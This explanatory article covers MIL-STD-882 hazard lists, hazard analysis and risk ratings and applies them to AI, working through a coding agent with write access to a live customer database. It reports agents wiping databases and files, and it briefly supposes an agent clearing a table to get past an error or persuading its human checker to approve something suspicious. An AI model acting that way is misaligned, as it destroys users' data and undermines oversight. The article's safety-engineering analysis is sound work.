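# Preliminary hazard lists, preliminary hazard analysis and hazard tracking under MIL-STD-882, and their use for AI

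## What the standard requires and how it has changed since 1969

MIL-STD-882 is the system safety standard of the United States Department of Defense. System safety engineers look for ways a system could kill or injure people, wreck equipment or damage the environment, and then remove or reduce those dangers. The Department issued the first edition in 1969 and the current one, revision E (*MIL-STD-882E System Safety*), in 2012, with a change in 2023. A programme that follows the standard in full draws up a preliminary hazard list (PHL) while the system is still a concept, gives each hazard a first risk rating in a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA), and records every hazard in a hazard tracking system (HTS) for the life of the system. Engineers have begun to apply the same tools to AI.

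The standard's main users are the government programme managers who buy aircraft, missiles, vehicles and computer systems, and the contractors who build them. All branches of the armed forces require the standard in development work, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an engineering paper on combining it with a car-industry safety standard.

The reason for starting early comes from aviation. Aircraft makers once used accidents to find out what to redesign, an approach engineers called "fly-fix-fly". The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces system safety to engineers' dissatisfaction with it. Safety changes are easiest to get approved while a design is still on paper. During the design of the F-18 fighter, a safety engineer persuaded the programme's managers that a proposed rise in the permitted temperature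 of the ducts carrying hot air from the engines was dangerous. Late changes are expensive. The Navy's F-14 needed 66 safety modifications between 1973 and 1982, which cost at least $110 million, while the contractor's share of the aircraft's safety programme cost about $5 million over ten years.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the F-14 airframe had a formal safety programme and still needed the modifications. The Agency also reports 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours for the F-14, against 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no formal safety programme. It concedes that newer technology, different contractors and different operating conditions probably explain part of the gap. The case for early analysis depends more on examples like the F-18 ducts than on measured savings.

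### Hazard, cause, mishap and risk

Revision E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. If a cracked dishwasher hose leaks onto a kitchen floor and somebody slips and breaks a wrist, the crack is the causal factor, the water on the floor is the hazard, and the fall is the mishap. The hazard exists before anyone falls, and mopping the floor removes the water but doesn't fix the hose.

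Revision E defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that the mishap will happen. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) instead used the likelihood that the hazard itself would occur. If a kitchen floor has a puddle every evening but someone falls and breaks a wrist only once in ten years, an analyst following 882A could rate the probability much higher than one following revision E.

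A single hazard has several risk ratings over its life. The initial risk is the first assessment, kept as a fixed baseline. The target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach through mitigation. Event risk applies to a particular configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or the system's entry into service. For the kitchen, the initial risk is the rating with the cracked hose, and the target risk is the rating the owner expects with a new one. If the owner gives a dinner party with tape round the crack, the event risk to the guests may be well above the target.

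### The eight elements of the process

Section 4 of revision E divides the work into eight elements. They follow a logical order, though a programme may have to repeat some of them.

1. Document the system safety approach. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which safety requirements apply and how the proper authorities will accept risk. The HTS belongs to this element, so the record exists before there is anything to put in it.
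2. Identify and document hazards. Analysts examine the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment, and they draw on accident data and lessons from similar systems. The PHL is the first pass at this. Every hazard they find goes into the HTS.
3. Assess and document risk. Analysts give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together yield a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The PHA starts here and supplies the initial risk.
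4. Identify and document mitigation measures. The PHA carries on into this element, since it also proposes candidate mitigations. The standard ranks these in an order of precedence, from designing the hazard out down to signs, procedures and training.
5. Reduce risk. The programme chooses among the candidates by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, puts them into effect and reports progress at its technical reviews.
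6. Verify, validate and document the reduction. Somebody has to show, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, that each measure is in place and that it works.
7. Accept the risk and document it. Before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, a designated authority must accept the remaining risk. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must first concur. One system may need several acceptances, for instance for successive tests.
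8. Manage risk over the life cycle. After the system enters service, the programme office maintains the HTS and watches for changes in users, missions, hardware and software. A new hazard, or a known one that proves worse than its rating, goes back for acceptance.

The 1977 edition is more explicit than Section 4 about when to do the PHA. It calls for a PHA at programme initiation, while the buyer is still comparing concepts. The analysis covers the hazards of each concept, so the results can affect the buyer's choice. In the next phase, the analysts update the PHA, or do it then if nobody has done one.

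### What binds a contractor

Much of the standard is binding only if the contract requires it. If a contract cites revision E but names no tasks, only Section 3 (the definitions) and Section 4 (the eight elements, with extra rules for software) apply. The tasks are separate descriptions of work, grouped into four series for management, analysis, evaluation and verification. The buyer chooses from them, and the contract must name each one chosen, because no task description includes the requirements of another. A contract that names Task 202 (the PHA) therefore does not require Task 201 (the PHL) or Task 106 (the HTS) unless it names them too.

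Even so, a basic hazard tracking system (HTS) is compulsory. Section 4 lists the minimum data it must contain, from identified hazards to risk acceptances, and gives both the contractor and the government access to them. A comparison of Section 4 and Task 106 by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) shows that Task 106 adds fields such as the causal factor and the system mode.

Section 4 also requires the contractor to identify and rate hazards, but it sets no phase by which a first list or rating must exist. A contractor could therefore start looking for hazards after the main design choices and still technically comply. The purpose of a preliminary list is to start that search early, but under revision E the contractor has to do so only if the contract requires it.

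### From the first edition to revision E

The standard grew out of missile work. In 1962 the Air Force published a safety specification for ballistic missiles, and in 1963 a broader one that also covered aircraft, spacecraft and electronics. The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882, *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), on 15 July 1969. It made a safety programme mandatory for every product and system the Department bought (Smith, 2008, *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*). Its scope already ran from concept formulation to operation, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882* (1969), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards. The first edition sorted hazards into levels but had no scale of probability.

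Revision A (1977) supplied that scale and made the acceptance of risk central to a safety programme. It treats the PHA as the analysis on which all the later ones build. It also requires "closed-loop procedures" to ensure that somebody resolves every identified hazard in good time. This is the principle of hazard tracking, though the revision doesn't prescribe a database. Besides the PHA, it lists hazard analyses for subsystems, for the system as a whole, and for operation and support, but it doesn't include a preliminary hazard list.

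Revision B (1984) was the first to treat software in any detail, and a 1987 notice expanded that treatment. Revision B also divided the work into individual tasks, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) then merged the separate software tasks into the general ones. Its numbers for hazard tracking (Task 106), the PHL (Task 201) and the PHA (Task 202) are still used today.

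The PHL was not in the 1977 standard but had its own task by 1993, so it was added in revision B or revision C. It was probably revision B, because that edition introduced the individual tasks. The PHL is therefore newer than the PHA, although it comes first in the process. Boeing already had a manual on the PHA, *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, by the end of the 1960s.

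Revision C was stricter by default than revision E is now. If a contract cited revision C without naming any task, the contractor still had to perform a PHA and keep a log of all hazards in the top three of the four severity categories, but the PHL was optional.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) dropped the tasks. It came out during acquisition reform, when the policy was to tell contractors what result the government wanted and leave the method to them. The Department moved the task descriptions to a separate reference collection, the Defense Acquisition Deskbook, and only the general requirements of Section 4 applied by default. Hazard tracking remained as the last of eight steps.

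McAllister, of the Air Force, and Turner, of the defence company Raytheon, reported that revision D had come to seem too watered-down, and added, "We overdid it." Revision E brought the tasks back at the request of both government and industry, although acquisition reform was meant to free industry from such instructions. Revision E also moved the tracking system from the last step to the first element. The tasks it added include functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system does, and an analysis for groups of interdependent systems.

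The first draft of revision E, which restored the tasks, dates from mid-2004, but the Department did not publish the revision until 11 May 2012. McAllister and Turner had hoped for publication in the autumn or winter of 2005, and in 2008 Smith expected it in mid-2009.

### Change 1, the working group and revision F

The only change to revision E so far concerns civilian harm. Change 1, which GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) dates to 27 September 2023, carries out part of a Department-wide plan to reduce harm to civilians in military operations. It is meant to bring that goal into the safety reviews of future weapon systems. DeLuca and Vega, two officials in the Department's engineering office, list it in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) among the actions the plan required in its first phase. In a companion presentation, they give the military reason, which is that success in battle can still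 end in strategic failure if forces do not protect civilians and the services they depend on. Section 4 already directed analysts to consider effects on the public, so the change gives more weight to a concern the standard had mentioned only briefly.

A larger review has been under way since 2021, when the Department chartered a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. The group was to recommend revising the standard, canceling it and adopting a non-government standard, or replacing some of its material with references to non-government standards. By October 2024, a technical team under the Air Force and the Navy had identified and prioritized 62 gaps in revision E, and the voting members had six meetings scheduled to review the list. The group had also drafted a request asking outside standards bodies whether they could meet the Department's needs, but had not yet sent it.

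Revision E has an obvious gap on AI, as its definitions, mandatory requirements and task list contain nothing specific to AI or machine learning. Section 3 defines software to include computer data as well as computer instructions, so a trained model counts as software and the software rules in Section 4 apply to it. At their strictest, those rules call for analysing the code, but this reveals little about a model whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. The working group does have a link to the Department's chief digital and AI office, according to the organisation chart in DeLuca and Vega.

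If that review leads the working group to recommend a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves, the Air Force will prepare revision F in increments, followed by revision G. The Department appears not to have published revision F by late 2026. The newest entry in GlobalSpec's edition history is Change 1, and the 1 May 2026 text of a safety supplement for an Air Force test complex, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites revision E. Revision E has been in force for fourteen years, longer than any earlier edition.

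## Listing and analysing hazards while the system is still a concept

An engineer could apply most of Task 201 and Task 202 to an AI system without changing them. But both tasks work best when the system resembles earlier ones and its designers know what it will be able to do.

### The preliminary hazard list

Under Task 201, the contractor starts the preliminary hazard list (PHL) shortly after "materiel solution analysis" begins. In this phase, the buyer compares ways to meet a need before anyone has settled on a design. The list covers hazards inherent in the concept, so the analyst asks what could go wrong with any system of this kind.

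The analyst then searches the records of similar and older systems. The Department of Defense's list of these records includes mishap and incident reports, hazard tracking systems, lessons learned, safety analyses, health information and test documents. The search also covers environmental problems at sites where the forces may test, base or maintain the system, environmental documents that federal rules require, and disposal plans.

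An entry needs only a brief description of the hazard and its causal factors. It goes into the hazard tracking system (HTS) without a risk rating or a mitigation, unless the contract requires more. The buyer may supply a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system.

Suppose a software company plans to introduce a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself to finish a task. The agent would be able to write to the company's live database of customer records.

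An analyst would soon find mishaps on similar systems. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a cause, mishandled junctions, that the analyst could add to the list. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so an agent that deletes the outer folder may also delete files stored elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

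The entry could then read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can delete or overwrite customer records in the live database. |
| Causal factors | The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. A developer's request is vague about which records to remove. A deletion follows a link to data outside the task. The agent clears a table to get past an error. |

The mishap would be the permanent loss of the records.

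### The preliminary hazard analysis

Besides rating each hazard and proposing mitigations, an analyst who carries out Task 202 has to widen the search and consider twenty possible sources of mishaps. They fall into four rough groups:

- **What the system contains:** components, energy sources, ordnance, hazardous materials, and materials that react badly with each other.
- **What it connects to or takes from elsewhere:** interfaces and controls, links to other systems, off-the-shelf products, and buildings and support equipment.
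- **How it behaves:** software, inadvertent activation, operating modes, and malfunctions.
- **How people use it and what it does to its surroundings:** the operating environment, procedures, human error, health hazards, life support, environmental impacts, and hazards peculiar to one event.

Ordnance and life support don't matter for the database agent, but other sources could add entries to the list. Off-the-shelf products, for example, would include the language model, which the company rents from an AI developer. If the developer updates the model, the agent may behave differently even though the company has changed nothing.

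For software, the task names four kinds of command error. The analyst must identify design criteria to control them, and those criteria go into the specifications. The agent could make all four:

- *Inadvertent command:* it deletes a table that nobody asked it to touch.
- *Failure to command:* it never starts the backup that should come before a change.
- *Untimely command or response:* it starts the change before the backup has finished.
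- *Inappropriate magnitude:* it deletes every record when the developer meant ten.

The analyst then looks for mitigations in the standard's order of precedence, which runs from the most effective kind to the least.

| Order of precedence | Candidate for the database agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material | Give the agent a read-only copy of the database and no access to the live one. |
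| 2. Alter the design to reduce severity or probability | Redesign the database to save a snapshot before each change, so that staff can restore it. |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | Automatically block any command that would delete more than 100 records. |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Alert the engineer on duty when the agent starts deleting records. |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Give the agent a written instruction never to delete customer records. |

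The read-only copy removes the hazard, but someone else has to make every change to the live data. The copy may also create a new hazard, because it contains customer data that could leak. Snapshots make a deletion much less severe but no less likely, provided the agent can't delete the snapshots too. The block stops a single large deletion, but not an agent that removes 90 records at a time. The alert is weak by itself, because few engineers could respond within the nine seconds Mallett reports.

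The Department wrote the fifth step for people, but an instruction to an agent also belongs there because it works only if the agent follows it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) advises developers to treat a language model as an unreliable component that may fail to follow instructions. Under Revision E, programmes should avoid relying on this step alone for hazards in the two worst severity categories, Critical and Catastrophic. If losing the database would cost the company several million dollars, the hazard is at least Critical, and the written instruction needs support from a measure higher in the table.

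### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI adapted the standard early on to Codex, a language model it had trained on public code from GitHub to write programs from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe an analysis of the service through which outside users could query Codex. They based their probability levels on revision E of the standard but wrote new severity categories.

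The team tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards. Engineers analysing a new jet engine already know roughly what engines do and how they fail, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, it handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed to write correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to be synchronized, and it could not plan a program across several modules.

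The team then used the results to inform its probability ratings. One hazard was that hostile states or groups could use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated this hazard 1E (Catastrophic, Improbable) because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. Coding agents can now handle broader tasks, so an analyst could not reuse that rating today.

Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards under six headings: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The more pressing ones included:

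- Codex suggests insecure code, which then compromises the software that people build with it.
- A programmer's code contains a subtle bug, and Codex continues it with more bugs.
- Codex writes code that encodes bias, for example an application that assumes there are only two genders.
- Developers trust the model too much and stop checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".
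- Codex displaces some programming jobs, or its users break software licences without knowing it.

Few of these would count as mishaps under revision E. The team therefore defined four losses of its own: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalization; discriminatory harm; and consequential error, where false information leads people or institutions to make damaging decisions. It added these losses to the severity categories and dropped the standard's dollar thresholds. It also renamed the two lower categories, Marginal and Negligible, as Major and Minor.

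The new categories are broader but harder to apply. "Direct harm" is Catastrophic, and the team's definition includes emotional injury. Taken literally, that definition puts an abusive message that makes someone suffer in the same category as a death. Discriminatory harm is Critical if it may put several people in hospital. The team rated the biased-code hazard Critical and Probable, although an application that misgenders people is unlikely to do that. The rating makes sense only under another part of the Critical category, consequential error to many individuals.

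For mitigation, the team recommended documenting the model's limits, capping how fast users can send requests, filtering outputs, and automatically checking the generated code. It also suggested highlighting generated code and adding short delays to keep programmers alert. Longer-term proposals included classifiers to detect malicious requests and retraining on curated data. The team sorted these measures by how soon a developer could implement them, whereas revision E ranks mitigations by effectiveness. Documentation therefore comes first in the Codex list but would come last in the standard's order. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that nobody yet knew how much each measure would reduce the risk.

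### An operational design domain for each application

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), by the lead author of the Codex analysis, still recommends building on MIL-STD-882E but criticizes the hazard sources in the Codex paper as "too general" for a systematic search. An analyst can't tell where to look next from a heading such as "applications".

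Khlaaf's remedy adapts the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe there may not be safe on city streets in snow. Her version for AI in general has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem arises, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. The analyst chooses an application, then works through every category and subcategory, looking for hazards that arise from their interactions.

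One of her sample entries concerns a classifier that looks for skin cancer in images:

| Field | Khlaaf's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people. |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin. |
| Application | Human health |
| People involved | End user |
| Part of the system | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
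| Asset | Data |
| Effect | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign. |

This is far more specific than "applications" or "system design", and a developer could act on it, for example by collecting more images. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design for particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Separate assessments take a lot of work. Her list has seventeen application areas, so a developer whose model serves all of them would need at least seventeen assessments.

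### How well the tasks fit AI

The search for similar systems works for only some AI hazards. An analyst can already find several reports of agents that deleted data. But Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has no precedent. An analyst could still list that hazard, but would have to work out its causes without accident reports.

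A concept of operations describes a particular use, so it is hard to write one for a general-purpose model such as a chatbot, which has no fixed use. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had this problem in *From Silos to Systems* when they analysed platforms that generate images from text. "Use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed the analysis to people making and publishing a storyboard for a video. Khlaaf would similarly limit the analysis to one application. Neither approach covers uses that nobody has thought of.

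These tasks are also poorly timed for companies that train models. Khlaaf observes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A list from the concept stage can include hazards that follow from the plan, such as giving the model access to the internet, but it will miss hazards from abilities that appear only in training. The Codex team started with tests of a finished model, so its analysis was not preliminary in the standard's sense. Rismani and colleagues warn that later retraining, updates and wider use can also outpace the safeguards. The tasks are much better suited to a company that builds a product on an existing model, because it can test the model while the product is still a concept.

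The word "unintentional" in the standard's definition of a mishap also excludes deliberate harm. The only planned events the definition includes are those that damage the environment. Excluding deliberate harm makes sense for weapons, which are meant to kill and destroy, but for AI it leaves out much of the concern, such as deaths that result when a criminal uses a coding model to write software that shuts down a hospital.

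The definition probably covers deaths caused by a model that sets out to do harm on its own, because no person intended them. This case is less clear, though, because the Department did not write the definition with such systems in mind.

A defence contractor can't change the definition, because Section 3 of the standard is mandatory. An AI company that adopts the standard voluntarily can delete the word "unintentional". Khlaaf and colleagues in effect did so when they included hostile states among the hazards of Codex. Khlaaf later argued that a safety analysis can include security threats as one type of hazard. Including attackers adds little work for the database agent, since snapshots and a block on bulk deletion also help against an attacker who tricks the agent. But an attacker, unlike a careless agent, has a reason to look for a way round the block.

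### STPA as a rival or a complement

Many researchers who want AI developers to borrow from safety engineering prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses that people want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. For the database agent, a developer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the engineer on duty can cut the agent off. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe to take it, to fail to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe case might occur.

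These questions resemble the four command errors in Task 202, but Task 202 applies them to software, while STPA also applies them to people and organisations. An STPA analyst would ask why the engineer on duty might see the alert and still not cut the agent off. One answer might be that a release is due that evening.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. The published safety frameworks of the leading developers, Mylius notes, mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to find hazards. The study took an existing sketch of a safety argument for such an agent and looked for causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. It found several kinds:

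- *Organisational:* staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- *Human:* the agent persuades the person who checks its work to approve something suspicious.
- *Technical:* a bug stops the agent's memory from resetting, and nothing checks that the reset worked.

A preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) could have found some of these causes. Human error and software malfunctions are both among the twenty sources in Task 202. Commercial pressure and the way a company divides authority are not, so STPA has an advantage there. The study doesn't show how large the advantage is, because the original sketch was not presented as complete and Mylius did not run a PHA for comparison. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

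Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar agent with three methods, including STECA, which is related to STPA but designed for early concepts. STECA starts from a concept of operations, which a buyer can also supply for Task 201. AI companies don't publish one, so the researchers assembled it from safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. In these they found someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to cut it back. Someone may hold that authority without appearing in public documents. Still, an analyst should find a missing responsibility at the concept stage, and Task 202 has no heading for it.

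The researchers rejected fault trees and several other traditional methods, mostly because these methods trace accidents to failed parts. They did not assess the PHA, which is less open to that objection because it also covers interfaces, procedures and human error. They also warned that different analysts using STPA or STECA would probably produce different lists of hazards.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise recommends STPA for finding risky scenarios that aren't obvious. But STPA does not estimate how likely a mishap is, so a programme that must rate its risks and get someone to accept them still needs a PHA. Khlaaf treats STPA as a necessary addition to hazard analysis, and the evidence supports her view better than replacing the PHA.

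The usual objection to adding another method is its cost. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. Hong and colleagues propose reducing the labour by giving part of it to language models. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they analysed a simple application that recommends hiking trails, listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

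Some results were useful, such as the hazard that the application might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. Others, such as poor personalization, would not be hazards under MIL-STD-882E. Hong and colleagues did not measure how many serious hazards the model missed. They warn that developers may rely on the model too much and that the volume of results quickly becomes unmanageable, so people still have to judge which hazards matter.

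An analysis tool can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted STPA tool and finds, for example, that the tool could email a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description and steer the analysis away from a real hazard.

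## Rating severity, probability and the control given to software

In a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA), a hazard's severity category and probability level form a risk assessment code (RAC), such as 2D, which a matrix converts into a risk level. Software gets a separate rating for how much control it has, because analysts can rarely estimate how often it will fail.

### Severity and probability

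The Department of Defense defines severity by harm to people, damage to the environment and cost. The worst of these sets the category.

| Severity | Harm to people | Damage to the environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
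| 3. Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The cost includes repairs, replacements, clean-up, injuries and known fines. Lost sales are not on the list.

Revision E describes the probability levels in words, and its Appendix A gives example numerical bands. A programme may use other bands but has to document them.

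| Probability | In the life of one item, the mishap is | Appendix A band |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B. Probable | Going to occur several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C. Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't occur | Under 1 in a million |
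| F. Eliminated | Impossible | None |

Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings can never bring a hazard down to F, so a written instruction to the database agent could not do so either, but removing the agent's access to the live database could.

The risk matrix combines the two ratings:

| | 1. Catastrophic | 2. Critical | 3. Marginal | 4. Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
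| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

### Rating the database agent

Suppose that losing the customer records would cost the company $3 million in repairs and fines, and that the agent destroys them once in every 100,000 tasks. The loss makes the mishap Critical, and the probability for a single task is Remote, so the code is 2D and the risk is Medium.

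But the company gives the agent 200,000 tasks a year. With a 0.00001 chance of a loss on each task, it should expect two losses a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000, or about 86%. Changing only the period over which the analyst counts therefore makes the probability Frequent, the code 2A and the risk High.

The company then adds the automatic block on bulk deletions, and the analyst estimates that this cuts the chance of a loss to 1 in a billion per task. Adding snapshots would cut the cost of a loss to $200,000.

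| Safeguards | Period | Chance of a loss | Cost of a loss | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One task | 0.00001 | $3 million | 2D | Medium |
| None | One year | 0.86 | $3 million | 2A | High |
| Block | One year | 0.0002 | $3 million | 2D | Medium |
| Block and snapshots | One year | 0.0002 | $200,000 | 3D | Medium |

Two of these rows have the code 2D, but the company loses its records about twice a year in one and about once in 5,000 years in the other. A code means little unless the analyst states the exposure period beside it. Appendix A calls for a specified exposure, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service, but the programme chooses it, so an analyst who wants a low rating can choose a short exposure.

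The risk level also depends on the number of users. If the agent's supplier has 1,000 customers like this company, all with the block, the chance that at least one of them loses its records in a year is about 18%. That makes the risk High for the supplier, although it is Medium for each customer.

Even with the period fixed, one cell can include very different risks, since the Remote band alone covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. The snapshots reduce the average yearly loss from $600 to $40, but the risk level stays at Medium. A manager who looked only at the level might conclude that the snapshots were a waste of money.

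### Why software gets a second rating

Engineers can work out a failure rate for pumps by running a thousand of them until they break. Software fails whenever it meets conditions that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at once. Revision E therefore warns that analysts can't base the failure probability of a single software function on historical data. It has them combine severity with a software control category instead.

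| Software control category | Meaning | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software has control, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and step in. | The agent deletes records with no independent check. |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software has control, but independent safeguards have time to step in. | A separate program checks each deletion before it runs and can block it. |
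| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition. | A developer approves every deletion, with the block and snapshots as further protection. |
| 4. Influential | The software gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap. | The agent lists records that look out of date. |
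| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over anything dangerous and gives no safety information. | The agent drafts release notes. |

The category and the severity together give the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
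| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the analysis and testing the software needs. It also sets the risk level the programme must record if it leaves that work unfinished.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing | Serious |
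| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Without safeguards, the database agent is in category 1 and the mishap is Critical, so its index is 1. The independent block moves the agent to category 2 and the index to 2. The alert to the engineer on duty would not change the category, because it leaves too little time to act. Snapshots make the mishap Marginal, which gives an index of 3 with or without the block. Snapshots did not change the risk level in the matrix, but with an index of 3 the company does not have to analyze the agent's design.

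The safeguards need analysis too, because Revision E classes anything that mitigates a Critical hazard as a safety-critical item. The block is still worthwhile for the company, because it can be a short, ordinary program that an engineer can read line by line.

The control categories were written for software that controls hardware, such as a missile launcher, but the agent controls data. To use them here, the company has to change "hardware" to something like "hardware or data". A defence programme would need formal approval for that change.

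An index of 1 means that the software needs the most work, not that the risk is High. If the work is incomplete, the programme manager must either pay to complete it or ask the proper authority to accept a High risk.

Once the work is done, the optional Appendix B suggests rating any software defect by how many independent safeguards remain to keep it from causing a Critical or Catastrophic mishap. The risk is High with no safeguards left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. For the agent with only the block, this gives Serious, whereas the matrix gave Medium. The Appendix B rating is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the estimate of 1 in a billion.

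### Two limits for trained models

Khlaaf identifies one limit on using these methods for AI: it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for a model, because its failures are too new and too variable to quantify as engineers do for industrial control equipment. She calls estimating the probability of such failures an open problem.

This limit matters less for the database agent than for rare disasters, because the company cannot count mishaps that have never happened. An agent that performs 200,000 tasks a year soon produces a record of attempted deletions that the company can count, though the count may be out of date after the developer updates the model.

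The other limit is that the usual ways of gaining confidence in software, such as analysing its code or proving it correct, don't carry over to trained models, because their code doesn't show what they have learned. Khlaaf still recommends these techniques for the ordinary software around a model. She cites a self-driving vehicle that accelerated out of control after its planning software produced a value that was not a number.

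A company therefore can't properly finish the index 1 work for a language model. Under the standard's rules, it would have to record a High risk or give the model less control.

### Military adaptations for AI

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), researchers working for the Navy, write in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that code analysis of a machine-learning function would probably be impossible, and that testing every input would take too long even for small systems. They advise programmes to reduce either the severity of the mishap or the control given to the software. For a Catastrophic mishap, moving the software from control category 1 to category 3 changes the index to 2, which does not require code analysis.

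However, index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. They list as an open question what this means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how a neural network works. Giving the model less control helps mainly because something else can then stop its mistakes. The lighter analysis is a much smaller benefit, because the model is no easier to understand.

Nagy and Sivapragasam developed their advice using a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The system was unfinished when they published, so the exercise doesn't show that their approach prevents mishaps.

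The same project led to a set of fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, which Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, presents to military buyers:

- **Tasks 1 to 3** establish whether a function counts as AI, why ordinary code would not do, and why the function needs its degree of autonomy.
- **Tasks 4 to 9** mostly concern data. The team ranks the features that the model should learn from, checks where the data come from, sets test data aside before any developer uses them, and plans for missing data.
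- **Tasks 10 to 12** measure the model's errors, including the balance between false alarms and misses.
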